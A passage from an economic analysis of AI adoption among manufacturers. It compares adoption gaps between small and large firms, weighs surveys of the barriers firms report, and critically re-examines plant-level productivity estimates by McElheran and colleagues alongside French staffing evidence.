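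The ICSB emphasises that small firms fell 11 percentage points further behind. It is equally true that the AI adoption rate of large firms fell from 4.3 times that of small firms to 3.0 times. The two measures moved in opposite directions because small firms' rate grew faster, by a factor of 2.5 against 1.7, but from a much lower starting point.

The difference in percentage points is how many more large firms than small firms use AI, out of every hundred of each. It was about 35 in 2025, up from 23 two years earlier. The ratio is how many times as likely a large firm is to use AI as a small one. It is a flawed measure of progress because it has to fall towards 1 as large firms approach 100% adoption, even if adoption by small firms never speeds up.

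A third measure, the odds ratio, avoids that ceiling. The odds of using AI are the number of users divided by the number of non-users. In 2025 they were 52.1/47.9, or 1.09, for large firms and 17.5/82.5, or 0.21, for small firms, so large firms' odds were 5.1 times as high.

| Year | Large firms | Small firms | Gap in points | Ratio | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 30.4% | 7.0% | 23.4 | 4.3 | 5.8 |
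| 2024 | 40% | 11.9% | 28.1 | 3.4 | 4.9 |
| 2025 | 52.1% | 17.5% | 34.6 | 3.0 | 5.1 |

If small firms' odds of using AI were always one-fifth of large firms' odds, 8% of small firms would use AI when 30% of large firms did, 17% when 50% did, 32% when 70% did and 64% when 90% did. The gap would widen from 22 to 33 to 38 percentage points and then shrink to 26, while the ratio of the large-firm rate to the small-firm rate would fall steadily from 3.8 to 1.4. The first half of that sequence looks very much like the OECD figures. A widening gap in points and a falling ratio are therefore what one would expect if small firms were following the same path as large ones with a constant delay. Small firms narrowed the delay slightly up to 2024 and have not clearly done so since.

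If small firms keep gaining about five percentage points a year, they will need more than six years to reach large firms' 2025 adoption rate. They will need about three years if their odds of adoption keep growing at the 2023 to 2025 pace.

In the United States, large firms pulled further ahead in 2026. Between the start of the year and October, their rate of AI use rose from around 30% to 40.7%, while the average for all firms, most of which are tiny, rose from about 18% to 23%. The gap in percentage points grew, and the ratio edged up from about 1.7 to 1.75. Manufacturers may catch up somewhat. The Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, found that they expected their use of AI to rise by five or six percentage points within six months, one of the larger increases of any sector. Such forecasts were right about the acceleration in AI use in early 2025.

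### Office work or production

A manufacturer that reports using AI most likely uses it in the office. The Census Bureau added detailed AI questions to its survey between November 2025 and February 2026, and about 117,000 businesses responded, roughly 10% of those it contacted. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, found that firms using AI most often applied it to sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%), and least often to production, distribution and sourcing. More than half of these firms used it in three functions or fewer.

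Those figures cover all industries, most of which make nothing physical, but European manufacturers show the same tendency. According to Inzonex, citing Eurostat, manufacturers with AI use it most often for marketing and sales (30.4%), followed by business administration (27.1%), so the share using it in production can be no higher than 27.1%. If about 19% of manufacturers use AI, as in the OECD data, then at most about 5% use it in production. The old Census question gave 4.7% for American manufacturers in 2025. These estimates mix countries and possibly years, but by both, no more than about one manufacturer in twenty uses AI in production.

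In Parsec's poll, by contrast, quality control was the top use, at 50%. Parsec sells software for the factory floor, and its respondents are probably more interested in such software than most manufacturers are.

Employees also use chatbots whether or not their company has adopted AI. According to Allen, the share of manufacturing workers using generative AI in their jobs rose by 14.5 points, or 58%, in the year to November 2025, which implies a level of about 40%. Around 12% of manufacturing firms reported any AI use then. Much of the difference is because most manufacturing workers are in large firms, but some of it reflects informal use. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* reports that 17.9% of American firms of all kinds say the business used AI in the last two weeks, while 22.6% say employees used it for work tasks in the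 last six months. The longer period would raise the second figure even if nobody used AI informally.

There is less evidence on whether small manufacturers use AI differently from large ones. *AI on the rise among European businesses* (Dell'Anna and Yilmaz, 2025) reports significant differences between large and small EU firms in how they use it. The ICSB argues that most small firms stop at generative AI and never build AI into their operations, but it gives no figures.

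The change in the American survey's question gives a rough idea, across all industries, of how the kinds of AI use differ between large and small firms. In September 2025, about 12% of firms with 250 or more employees used AI in producing goods or services, and by February about 30% used it in any function. For firms of every size, the figures were about 10% and 18%. Office uses thus seem to make up a larger share of AI use in large firms than in small ones. But many of the small firms are consultancies and design studios that use chatbots as production tools, so the pattern may well be different in manufacturing.

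Spending data are more informative about small firms. In JPMorganChase's data, the median small business that paid for AI in 2025 spent about $30 a month, the price of one or two chatbot subscriptions. About 63% spent $40 or less, and only 16% spent more than $150. The hypothetical inspection service at $3,000 a year would cost $250 a month, so few of these firms could be buying anything like it as a separate AI service. Some may have inspection software built into a camera or machine that the bank's records do not classify as AI.

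## Surveys of firms' reasons for not using AI

Several organisations have surveyed firms about what stops them from using AI. Cost ranks first in one survey and last in another, and hardly any of the surveys list a shortage of data as an option.

### American plant managers in 2021

In its 2021 factory survey, the Census Bureau asked plant managers about the main barriers to using AI. McElheran and colleagues report that 43% named cost, 28% difficulty identifying a business use, 12% the level of AI expertise at the plant, and 9% employees' attitudes. About 1% named uncertainty about regulations or industry standards. Nearly 6% reported no barriers and said their plant used AI widely.

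These shares add up to 99%, so each manager probably gave a single answer. If so, the 12% would include only plants where lack of expertise was the main problem, and some managers who chose cost may have lacked expertise too. Plants that did not report a lack of expertise used about 8% more AI than those that did, and McElheran and colleagues use this difference as a statistical instrument.

"Cost" is also ambiguous. The owner of the hypothetical machining shop would choose it after turning down an inspection system that costs $25,000 a year and saves only $20,000. A plant with ten times the output would buy the same system, so the shop's underlying obstacle is low output. But much of the price of a custom system pays for engineers' time, and some pays for labelling pictures. A shop with its own engineer and a well-kept archive of faulty parts might pay much less. The 43% could therefore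 include plants held back by low output, missing staff or missing data.

The average plant in the sample had about 170 employees, and most plants belonged to firms with several sites, where a manager without an engineer can ask headquarters for help. Independent 40-person shops may have different reasons for not using AI.

### Later surveys

The European Central Bank (ECB) and the European Commission surveyed euro-area executives in December 2025. *Adoption and investment in AI across the euro area*, by Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues, analyses the answers of 4,614 firms that used AI lightly or not at all. Each firm could choose up to two main reasons from a list of six. A lack of AI skills came first, at 25%. The paper describes this as a share of firms, but it is probably a share of all answers, because the six shares add up to 101% even though firms could give two reasons. If every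 firm gave two, about half of them named skills. In industry, which includes manufacturing, the share for skills was 26%, with incompatible systems and ethical concerns close behind.

Soileau and Harris (2025) surveyed only American manufacturers for Auburn University's *Smart Manufacturing Adoption Study 2025*. They recruited through bodies such as the Society of Manufacturing Engineers and received 117 responses, 81% of them from sites with fewer than 500 employees. Members of such bodies probably follow technology more closely than most manufacturers do, yet respondents ranked lack of awareness as the biggest barrier to AI. For automation, they ranked high cost first and lack of capital second. More of them used automation (37%) than AI (11%), so cost may become the main barrier to AI once manufacturers know what they would be buying.

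The OECD's 2026 survey reached 2,018 small firms through online platforms. According to EntNerd's *OECD Study*, a news summary, the most common obstacles were maintenance costs, lack of time for training and hardware costs. These answers concern digital tools in general, and the sample leans towards digital firms. The ECB and Auburn lists omit lack of time for training, but it matters in a small shop, which has nobody to stand in for an inspector who is away on a course.

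In Britain, the ONS asked firms in June 2026 whether anything had prevented or delayed AI adoption in the previous three months. Among firms with ten or more employees, 41% reported no barrier and 35% used AI, so at least 6% neither used AI nor reported a barrier. Lack of expertise was one of the most common barriers, reaching 18% among firms with 100 to 249 employees, while cost ranged from 7% to 14% across size bands.

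The British government also runs its own telephone survey. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026*, published in October 2026, draws on 3,503 interviews from January to April and 50 longer follow-up conversations. It covers the whole economy, but none of its seven case studies is of a manufacturer. The 2025 wave, *AI Adoption Research*, came from the government's science and technology department, DSIT. Technopolis Group, which helped to run that wave, reports that 80% of businesses neither used AI nor planned to, and that the top barriers included having no identified need for AI and limited AI skills.

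| Source | Who answered | Reasons each could give | Most common answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| McElheran and colleagues | US plant managers, 2021 | Probably one | Cost 43%, no clear use 28%, expertise 12% |
| Ferrando and colleagues | Euro-area firms with little or no AI use, 2025 | Two | Skills 25%, data, privacy or ethics 19%, incompatible systems 19% |
| Soileau and Harris | US manufacturers, 2025 | Three, ranked | Awareness 22%, business cases 20%, skill gaps 17% |
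| EntNerd, on the OECD survey | Small firms on online platforms | Several | Maintenance cost 39%, training time 38%, hardware cost 37% |
| ONS | UK firms with ten or more employees, 2026 | Any number | No barrier 41% |

### Why the rankings disagree

The surveys disagree partly because they word the answers differently. In the ECB survey, only 9% of answers named the cost option, which said that AI costs exceed expected benefits. An executive can call a system expensive without knowing what it would save, but needs some idea of the savings to choose that option. Soileau and Harris split money into "lack of capital" and "high costs", and staff into "workforce shortages" and "workforce skill gaps". Splitting a reason in two lowers the rank of each half. For automation, the two money answers together make up 37%, more than twice the share of any other single answer.

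Firms were also thinking of different products. A plant manager in 2021 would have had in mind a camera system or maintenance software. By December 2025, an executive could count a $30-a-month chatbot as AI, which would help explain why fewer complained about the price.

The surveys also cover firms at different stages of adopting AI. Of the 4,614 firms that answered the ECB's question, 2,914 already used some AI and were explaining why they did not use more. Their answers concern the difficulty of expanding AI use, which may be quite different from the difficulty of starting. The ONS lets firms answer that they have not attempted to use AI, and omits those answers from its chart of barriers.

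### Small firms and large firms

In the ECB data, small firms were no more likely than large ones to cite skills, which made up 24% of answers from firms with fewer than 250 employees and 26% from larger firms. Large firms more often cited incompatible systems (23% versus 17%) and data, privacy and ethics (23% versus 16%).

Staff shortages may not be equally serious at every firm size, even when firms give the same survey answer. A large company may be looking for its tenth data scientist while a small one has nobody who can install a sensor, and both would choose "lack of AI skills". Firms backed by venture capital named a lack of skills most often, at 39%. They are among the most advanced users, and the firms trying hardest to use AI may notice the shortage most.

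The answer that AI is not useful varied most clearly with firm size. It made up 23% of answers from firms with fewer than ten employees, 21% for those with ten to 49, 12% for those with 50 to 249 and 8% for larger firms. But this could be because a larger share of the small firms were non-users. Among firms with fewer than ten employees, 41% did not use AI and 50% used it rarely or moderately, so nearly half of those answering were non-users. Among firms with 250 or more employees, the figures were 13% and 79%, so about one in seven of those answering was a non-user.

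If "not useful" made up half of the answers from non-users and 1% of those from light users, whatever the firm's size, the four shares would be 23%, 20%, 14% and 8%, almost exactly what Ferrando and colleagues found. Small non-users may therefore be no more dismissive of AI than large non-users. Checking this would require ECB data broken down by non-users and light users within each size class.

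### Data problems appear late

Soileau and Harris's list of eight barriers has no option for missing or poor data. The ECB's list combines data with privacy and ethical concerns in one option, so an owner who fears leaking customers' drawings would give the same answer as one with no usable records. Eurostat's *The use of artificial intelligence technologies in the European Union* (2026) draws on a survey that includes difficulties with data availability or quality as an option, alongside expertise, cost and incompatible systems. However, Eurostat asks this question only of enterprises that have considered using AI, which excludes many of the least interested firms.

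Even if a survey offers the right answer, a manager who has never tried a machine learning project has little reason to choose it. In the 2021 factory survey, 91% of plants kept at least some information in digital form, and most managers would assume this was enough for machine learning until somebody tried to train a model.

The machining shop's owner might give three different answers in three years, even though the shop had all three problems from the start. In the first year, the owner has seen only an advertised price of $25,000 a year and chooses cost as the reason. Then a vendor lends the shop a camera, the inspector finds that most of the 600 parts have no pictures of faults, and the owner chooses data. When the shop starts collecting pictures, the inspector has no time to label them, and the owner chooses skills or time.

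Complaints about incompatible systems seem to follow this pattern. They made up 23% of answers in the five euro-area countries where AI use is most widespread, compared with 19% overall. Firms usually discover such problems when they try to connect systems. The relatively few mentions of data problems in these surveys are therefore weak evidence against the data explanation, especially for firms that have never started an AI project.

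### Two readings of "no clear use"

The 28% of plant managers who could not identify a use for AI may have been right. The cost models imply that almost no small firm should build its own vision system, and a make-to-order shop gains little from better forecasts. Many plants also had a cheaper alternative. In 2021, about 65% of plants used predictive analytics (statistical or rule-based models that forecast from past data) and 23% used AI, so at least 42% had predictive analytics without AI. If a simple control chart already warns a plant when a lathe is drifting out of tolerance, its manager can reasonably doubt that AI would add much. If these managers were right, low adoption is sensible, and a programme that persuades such plants to buy AI wastes their money.

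The other possible explanation is that nobody at these plants could recognise a use for AI. The machining shop's owner may not know that 1,000 past orders a year could train a model to estimate machining hours. The estimator knows the orders but not the models, and a software salesperson who understands the models doesn't know whether the machinists record their actual hours. Soileau and Harris's results fit this explanation, since lack of awareness and lack of business cases ranked first and second among the barriers to AI. Manufacturers in their survey learned about new technology mainly from peers and case studies, which are scarce when few similar shops have tried the technology.

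A randomised trial within the ECB survey offers some further support. Interviewers asked firms what share of similar domestic firms had invested in AI, and the average guess was about 18 percentage points too low. A random half of the firms were then told the actual figure, and they raised the share of their own investment that they planned to spend on AI by nearly two percentage points, compared with an average plan of 9%. At least some firms, then, had not based their plans on careful calculation.

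But the firms learned only what their competitors were doing, not anything about their own production. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that fear of missing out may explain the response. Large firms also underestimated their competitors more than smaller firms did, so such underestimation cannot explain why small firms lag.

Non-users' plans are no more conclusive. According to the ECB, nearly half of euro-area firms that did not use AI in 2025 planned to invest in it in 2026. In the American survey by Bonney and colleagues, 18% of firms used AI around the start of 2026 and 22% expected to within six months, which would be a net gain of about one non-user in twenty. The American figure covers a shorter period and gives much more weight to tiny firms. A firm that now plans to use AI may also have been right not to use it earlier, since the tools have improved and become cheaper.

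Both readings can also apply to the same shop. Its owner would be right to see no use for machine learning in demand forecasting but might be wrong to see none in quoting.

In a case between the two, a use exists but costs more to find than it would save. Suppose a consultant charges $10,000 to study a plant and finds a use that saves $1,000 a year for five years. The owner would lose $5,000. A plant with ten times the output might save $50,000 over the same period from the same study. Searching for uses is a fixed cost, so an owner who never investigates may be uninformed and still be making a sensible decision.

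### Evidence that would separate them

An experiment could distinguish these cases. Researchers would find small plants whose managers report no clear use for AI and send an engineer to a random half of them for a week or two. The engineer would propose uses and help install any that the owner chose to pay for. A year later, researchers would compare scrap, labour hours and profit across the two groups, including the plants that bought nothing.

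If the managers were right that they had no use for AI, the visited plants would do no better than the others. If they had uses but lacked the staff to see them, the visited plants would save more than the systems cost. If those savings covered the systems but not the engineer's fee, a firm would lose money by hiring the engineer itself, though a cheaper or shared engineer might change that. People hired to find uses for AI generally find some, so counting the engineer's proposals would not be enough to show which explanation is right.

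Comparing existing plants is easier but less reliable. If a lack of technical staff is the problem, plants with an engineer should report "no clear use" less often than plants without one that have similar products and order sizes. However, some firms hire an engineer because they have already seen a use, which would produce the same pattern. Surveying the same plants every year would help show whether their answers changed before or after they hired an engineer.

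At little extra cost, statistical offices could ask managers who report no clear use for AI which uses they considered and who assessed them. An owner who priced a camera system and rejected it gives much better evidence about whether AI is useful to the firm than one who has never looked.

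## Plant-level studies: who adopts and who gains

McElheran and colleagues used official records to link what managers reported about AI to what their plants produced, covering tens of thousands of American plants and firms. Plants that used more AI were slightly less productive at first, but firms that had adopted early grew faster in the following years. Among job shops and single-plant firms, managers who did not see expertise as the main obstacle used no more AI than those who did. This finding bears on whether a lack of technical staff holds small manufacturers back.

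### Whom the data cover

The Census Bureau sent its factory survey for 2021 to about 53,500 plants, and 67.6% of them answered. The regressions use about 28,500 plants, which were 29 years old on average.

The U.S. Census Bureau did not send its 2021 Management and Organizational Practices Survey to most small manufacturers. It left out about 187,000 small and medium-sized companies with a single site to spare them the paperwork, and its estimates do not represent them, according to its *Methodology*. Those companies run 64% of manufacturing plants, according to the document that justified the survey to the White House budget office (U.S. Census Bureau, *2021 Management and Organizational Practices Survey*, 2021). McElheran and colleagues nevertheless describe their weighted statistics as representative of roughly 300,000 plants. That is about the sum of the 187,000 excluded companies and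 the 102,000 plants from which the Bureau drew its sample, so the adoption rate of 22.8% probably describes only the 102,000.

If the Bureau left out the smallest firms by headcount, its cut-off was a little above 20 employees, so the 40-person machining shop might have received a form but a ten-person shop would not have.

The second dataset follows about 55,000 manufacturing firms. It combines a survey of the technology they used in 2017 with their production records for 2012 and 2017 and their growth up to 2021. It includes many more single-plant firms than the first, so it is more useful for studying small manufacturers. The average firm had 344 employees, but a few very large firms raise that average considerably.

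The researchers combined all the plant survey's answers about AI into one index. Plants reported whether they used AI in six functions, such as quality control, maintenance and sales forecasting, and whether their production relied on particular technologies, such as machine vision. Each use counted as one, while non-use or only testing a technology counted as zero. The researchers then rescaled the total so that the average plant scored 0 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely plants differ, was 1.

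Their results all describe a plant that scores one standard deviation higher on the index, which is hard to picture. If the index recorded only whether a plant used any AI, users would score about 2.4 standard deviations above non-users. But the index also rises with the number of uses, so a plant with one modest application may score much closer to the non-users.

### Which plants use AI

McElheran and colleagues compared plants of the same size, industry and production type, with similar shares of graduates among their staff. Prior use of predictive analytics had by far the strongest link with AI. A plant one standard deviation higher on predictive analytics scored 0.39 higher on the AI index. The same difference in process-focused management, such as setting production targets and regularly reviewing performance indicators, was linked to a score only about 0.04 higher.

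Spending on cloud computing was also linked to AI use, but only weakly. Plants that spent twice as much scored less than 0.01 higher on the AI-use index. Spending on a plant's own computers and servers was not linked to AI use. Plants that relied on descriptive statistics, such as dashboards and summary tables, used slightly less AI than otherwise similar plants.

The link with predictive analytics fits all three explanations for the adoption gap. A plant that already forecasts machine failures has usable records and somebody who understands them, and it probably produces enough to make forecasting worthwhile. The survey's design may exaggerate the link, because managers answered questions about both technologies for the same six functions, and those who overreport one may also overreport the other.

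Reported AI use was lower where managers tied pay to production targets and promoted on performance, and higher in plants with more unionised workers. Neither result has an obvious explanation. In their shorter 2026 article, McElheran and colleagues report that size is among the significant predictors of AI use, but that a plant's earlier productivity does not predict it. They conclude that a lack of organisational readiness is a key barrier. That is plausible, but their measures of readiness partly reflect past investment, which depends on whether a plant is big enough to recover the cost.

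### Lower productivity, then faster growth

New technology can lower output before raising it. McElheran and colleagues give the example of a production line whose software searches for better machine settings. Each trial setting may slow the line or spoil parts, but the software learns from every unit produced. If it needs 2,000 pieces of one design to find the best settings, a plant making 5 million identical parts a year would produce that many in a morning. The machining shop, which averages 83 pieces per design a year, would need 24 years.

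Reorganisation also costs money, since plants may hold extra inventory or run a backup line while they learn whether the new system is reliable. Economists had already found such a J-curve, in which productivity falls and then rises, in listed American companies that invested in software and research.

The apparent early gain from AI almost disappears when plants are compared with others of similar size in the same industry. Without those controls, plants with one standard deviation more AI had about 10% more value added, which is roughly sales minus bought-in materials and services. With them, the difference was 0.6%, which is indistinguishable from zero. A vendor that compares its customers with all other plants could easily report the 10%.

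With controls for management, age and capital equipment, plants with more AI were 1.33% less productive for the labour and capital they used. The margin of error runs from about zero to 2.7%. Most of this small loss appeared only with the control for capital equipment, because plants with more AI also had more machinery. Many datasets do not record capital, which may help explain why other studies based on official surveys disagree about AI's short-run effect on productivity.

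The panel of firms also makes it possible to compare each firm with its own past, which removes the effect of permanent differences between firms, such as a good location or a gifted owner. The researchers assumed that no firm used AI in 2012. Firms with one standard deviation more AI in 2017 had become 1.9% less productive since 2012 relative to the others, and their sales were 2.6% lower. This comparison does not remove the effect of temporary differences. For example, a firm that is losing customers may buy AI to cut costs, and the data would then show falling sales alongside new AI.

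Among firms that stayed in business from 2017 to 2021, those that used more AI in 2017 grew faster. One standard deviation more AI use was associated with 0.8 percentage points more employment growth over the four years, 0.5 points more revenue growth and 0.3 points more growth in revenue per worker. These gains are much smaller than the earlier losses. If sales fell 2.6% behind and then regained half a point every four years, the average firm would need about two decades to catch up. However, the recovery may speed up, and some firms had probably adopted AI well before 2017 and already passed their lowest point. McElheran and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from their data when the gains begin to outweigh the losses.

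The growth figures also leave out firms that closed. Suppose 100 firms of equal size adopt AI, ten close and the other 90 grow by 5%. Total output falls by 5.5%, but the figures show 5% growth. This distorts the comparison with other firms only if AI users closed more often. The researchers expect some upward bias in the long-run estimates.

### An instrument made from managers' answers

Firms choose whether to use AI, so simply comparing users with non-users can mislead. If better-run plants adopt more, their other strengths may hide part of the productivity loss. The researchers therefore wanted an instrument, meaning something that changes AI use but has no other connection with productivity. They used answers to the survey question about barriers, in which 12% of managers named a lack of AI expertise.

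The other 88% of plants scored 0.083 standard deviations higher on the AI index, after all the controls, and had about 6% less value added per worker. If managers' answers about expertise are connected with output only through AI, the extra AI must have caused that 6% loss.

Scaling up to a full standard deviation means dividing by 0.083, or multiplying by about 12. The calculation uses logarithms, so the percentage loss cannot exceed 100%. Value added per worker is 54% lower. After allowing for capital, a gap of about 5% scales up to a loss of 44%, with a margin of error from 13% to 65%. The same calculation implies that annual profits fall by $11.3 million, about as much as the average plant earned.

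Press coverage has often given a larger figure. MIT Sloan's *The ‘productivity paradox’ of AI adoption in manufacturing firms* puts the loss at around 60 percentage points, following the April 2025 draft by McElheran et al. (2025). Both versions have the same underlying estimate, 0.59 on the logarithmic scale, but the draft reported it directly as a percentage, while the December version correctly converted it to 44%.

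This loss is estimated only for plants that would use AI if expertise were no obstacle but not otherwise, which the researchers calculate are about 3% of the sample. It does not apply to the average AI user. Some plants would use AI whether or not they had the expertise, because they expect to gain so much that they would hire or train people if necessary. Others would not use it even with an expert on site. The instrument cannot be used to estimate AI's effect on either group, because expertise does not change whether they use it.

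These marginal plants have 42% higher odds than the average plant of belonging to a multi-plant firm, and 60% lower odds of being highly digitised. They are also less likely to be at headquarters. An outlying plant of a larger company, with poor records and little support from the head office, may well lose more from AI than most plants.

### Whether the 44% is credible

McElheran and colleagues tested the instrument in several ways. If managers who lack AI expertise also ran their plants badly in other respects, plants without the expertise problem should be more productive, but they are 6% less productive. The researchers also tried another answer to the barriers question, that the plant already uses AI widely. Plants whose managers gave this answer did use much more AI but showed no productivity loss, so the question does not automatically produce losses.

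Those tests do not address a bias in the opposite direction. Most of the other 88% of managers probably named cost or the lack of a use instead. A manager who names expertise has probably already found a use for AI and a way to pay for it. Such plants could be more prosperous than plants that rule AI out on cost, which would make the other 88% look less productive even if AI had no effect.

The calculation multiplies the gap by 12, so even a small bias of this kind produces a large error in the estimated loss. If half of the 5% gap has causes other than AI, the estimated loss falls from 44% to 25%. If nine-tenths of it does, the estimated loss falls to about 6%.

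The marginal group also seems too small to explain the whole gap. If only 3% of plants changed their use of AI, and they account for the entire 5% gap in productivity, each must have lost about 80% of its productivity, which few factories would survive. This calculation treats AI use as all or nothing, and plants that only used AI more intensively could share the loss. Still, it seems more likely that part of the gap has another cause.

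The researchers do not claim that this method gives "definitive 'causal' estimates", although their conclusion states flatly that early adoption causes losses. All three approaches point to a loss, and the two that do not rely on the barriers question put it at 1% to 2%. The panel estimate of 1.9% is the most relevant for a small manufacturer, because the panel includes more small firms and the estimate does not depend on how managers answered one question.

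### Job shops and single-plant firms

The instrument's weakest results are the most informative for small manufacturers. McElheran and colleagues ran the same comparison for different groups of plants. For each group, the table shows how much more AI plants used if they did not name expertise, how their value added per worker differed, and the difference this implies for a full standard deviation of AI. For continuous-flow and older plants, the middle column is the product of the published estimates.

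| Group | Difference in AI use (standard deviations) | Difference in value added per worker | Implied effect of one standard deviation more AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All plants | +0.083 | −6% | −54% |
| Continuous-flow plants | +0.136 | −5% | −33%, not clearly different from zero |
| Plants aged 25 years or more | +0.068 | −9% | −76% |
| Job shops | −0.020, not clearly different from zero | −2%, not clearly different from zero | None |
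| Single-plant firms | −0.015, not clearly different from zero | −1%, not clearly different from zero | None |

Among job shops and single-plant firms, plants whose managers did not name a lack of expertise as the barrier used no more AI than plants whose managers did. This suggests that a lack of technical staff was not the main obstacle for these firms, since plants without that obstacle should have used more AI.

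McElheran and colleagues expected this result. They argue that products in a job shop vary so much from order to order that machine vision rarely has enough repeated cases to learn from, and that single-plant firms usually lack the scale to justify AI. They cite Brynjolfsson, Jin and McElheran (2021), who found that the benefits of predictive analytics also depended on making few products in large volumes. On this reading, data and output limit AI use before expertise matters. If the machining shop hired a capable engineer, it would still have fewer than two faulty pieces per design to train a model on.

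Complementarity leads to the same prediction for a different reason. If an engineer is worth hiring only when a plant has several AI systems to tune, expertise would make a difference only in large plants, even though it is useful in small ones too.

Alternatively, the survey may have been unable to detect an effect in job shops and single-plant firms. Sampling error could be only part of the reason. The margins of error are wide, but the true figure could be at most about 0.05 in job shops and 0.04 in single-plant firms, compared with 0.083 for the average plant. Expertise therefore seems to matter less in these groups than elsewhere, at least as the survey measured it.

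The survey measured expertise poorly. Managers could lack an expert and still name cost as the barrier. If most managers in these groups never got as far as looking for an engineer, the comparison is largely between two sets of plants without one. Managers who know little about machine learning may also misjudge whether their plant has the expertise. The single-plant firms in the sample are large, because the Bureau did not survey smaller ones.

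The evidence weakly suggests that data and scale are the first obstacle in these plants. It does not show which matters more, because the groups overlap. Many job shops are small independent firms, and many single-plant firms are job shops. Comparing single-plant firms in continuous-flow production with job shops owned by large companies would help. If data are the obstacle, expertise should be associated with more AI use in the small continuous-flow plants but not in the job shops. If scale is the obstacle, the reverse is more likely, since a large parent can spread the cost of a system over several sites.

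### Continuous-flow plants and older plants

McElheran and colleagues conclude that continuous-flow plants have a smaller productivity dip because steady production of a few products suits prediction. The effect of expertise on AI use rises with volume, from nothing in job shops to 0.136 in continuous-flow plants, which is consistent with the data explanation. The evidence for a smaller dip is weaker, because the gap in value added per worker is nearly the same in continuous-flow plants (5%) as in all plants (6%). The implied dip is smaller mainly because the researchers divide this gap by a larger difference in AI use. If part of the gap has nothing to do with AI, the apparent advantage of continuous-flow plants would shrink.

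The results on age are firmer, because the panel of firms shows the same pattern without the instrument. The loss grows steadily with a firm's age. In the panel, one standard deviation more AI was associated with slightly higher productivity in a ten-year-old firm, no difference at about 13 years, and 3.4% lower productivity in a 40-year-old firm. Younger firms also gained more afterwards. Firms that put more emphasis on entering new markets and launching new products lost less, while emphasis on low prices made no clear difference.

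These results matter for policy because small manufacturers differ in how much they are likely to gain from AI. On these figures, AI looks like a reasonable investment for a ten-year-old medical device maker that is winning new customers, but a doubtful one for a 40-year-old foundry of the same size that still supplies the same three customers.

Older plants seem to lose partly because they abandon good routines. Using the instrument again, the researchers estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in AI lowered the management score of plants older than 25 years by 0.83 standard deviations more than it did in younger plants. Fewer workers knew the production targets, and staff below management level reviewed performance figures less often. For example, an operator who used to report a rising scrap rate on the whiteboard may have stopped looking, assuming the software would catch it.

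To estimate how much this matters, McElheran and colleagues borrowed the effect of good management on productivity from a field experiment in Indian factories. The December version of their paper attributes roughly half of the older plants' losses to abandoned routines, while the Bureau's abstract of the April version attributes about a third. The December figure comes from dividing one percentage loss (32%) by another (68%), but percentage losses compound instead of adding up. On the logarithmic scale, where they do add up, the share is 35%, so the April figure is better. Both figures depend on the instrument and on the assumption that routines raise productivity as much in an American plant as in an Indian textile mill.

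Plants with strong production monitoring use more AI, but older plants that use more AI tend to lose some of that monitoring. Younger plants did not, so the loss does not look inevitable. It takes little effort for a small shop to keep its daily scrap count and morning meeting after installing a camera.

### Gains at sister plants

When one plant of a company uses AI, its sister plants may gain. McElheran and colleagues estimated that a plant's value added per worker was about 40% higher for each additional standard deviation of AI use at the company's other plants. They suggest that cloud-connected systems can spread a solution found at one site to the others. A plant's own AI use still lowered its productivity.

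The 40% is probably too high. This estimate uses a different instrument, the number of other plants in the company whose managers did not name a lack of expertise. Nearly nine in ten managers did not name it, so the instrument is close to a count of the company's other plants. The listed controls include whether a company has several plants but not how many. If companies with 50 plants are more productive than companies with two for other reasons, such as cheaper purchasing, the estimated effect of AI would include that difference.

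Even a smaller gain could help explain the adoption gap. Suppose a company with five plants tries a system at one of them and loses $200,000 in the first year. If each of the other four then gains $60,000 by using lessons from the first, the company is $40,000 ahead. An independent shop that runs the same trial at a fifth of the cost loses $40,000 and has no other plants where it can recover the loss.

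The gain may also come mostly from moving orders between plants rather than from learning. A company could shift orders to its other plants while it reorganises the first, which would temporarily raise their output per worker. An independent shop can't do this either, so if its new scheduling system fails in the week of a large order, the customer has to wait.

An outside body could in principle replace the missing sister plants by running a trial in one small shop and sharing the lessons with others. It is uncertain how much of the benefit would carry over. Sister plants often make similar products on similar machines and answer to the same managers, whereas independent shops compete with each other and have good reason not to share their successes.

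### Factories before chatbots

The panel data on AI use date from 2017 and the plant survey data from 2021, before generative AI came into wide use. The AI was mostly cameras, forecasting models, maintenance software and robots. Much of the measured disruption came from changing physical production. According to the instrumental-variable estimates, plants that used more AI built up stocks of half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut their workforce.

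An estimator can use a chatbot to draft quotes without rearranging the shop floor, so the productivity dip from a $30-a-month subscription should be very small. The chatbot may cause other problems, such as a wrongly priced job, but these are easier to reverse than a redesigned production line.

The old estimates for industrial AI are probably too pessimistic, though nobody knows by how much. Vendors have since built trained models into more machines, and coding software has made it cheaper to connect systems. McElheran and colleagues themselves expect losses to shrink as experience spreads. Some conditions associated with losses have changed less. A plant with paper records has the same gaps in its data as it did in 2021, and a 40-year-old firm still has decades of habits to rework. McElheran told MIT Sloan that firms that have already digitised have a much easier time, because their past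 data predict well what comes next. A job shop that makes a different part every week would get less help from its past data, however well it kept them.

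## Staffing records and worker surveys: the role of in-house technical staff

Payroll records and CVs show whom a firm employs, whereas plant managers may misjudge how much expertise their plant has. In France, firms with more ICT engineers (staff who design and run information and communication systems) were more likely to use AI. The evidence for manufacturers alone is much weaker. Most firms that use AI buy it instead of building it.

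### ICT engineers in French firms

*Human after all* (Fontanelli, Calvino and colleagues, 2025) combined a 2019 survey by France's statistics office with payroll records and company accounts for 7,427 firms with at least ten employees. In the survey, 11% of firms reported using software or equipment containing AI in 2018. The researchers used the payroll records to calculate the share of each firm's staff in six skilled groups: ICT engineers, other engineers, ICT technicians, other technicians, executives, and supervisors and similar staff.

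Only the share of ICT engineers predicted AI use. Among firms with similar sales, age, equipment, software and industry, a firm whose share was ten percentage points higher was about 1.5 percentage points more likely to use AI. ICT engineers made up about 6% of staff at firms that used AI and 1.5% at other firms, while the share of other engineers was about the same in both groups.

Firms might hire engineers because they already plan to use AI. Fontanelli and colleagues therefore replaced each firm's 2018 staffing with the staffing that its 2011 records predicted, since very few European firms could have been using AI in 2011. The estimate barely changed. Firms that used AI in 2018 already had a share of ICT engineers three percentage points larger than other firms did in 2010, and that gap did not grow before 2018.

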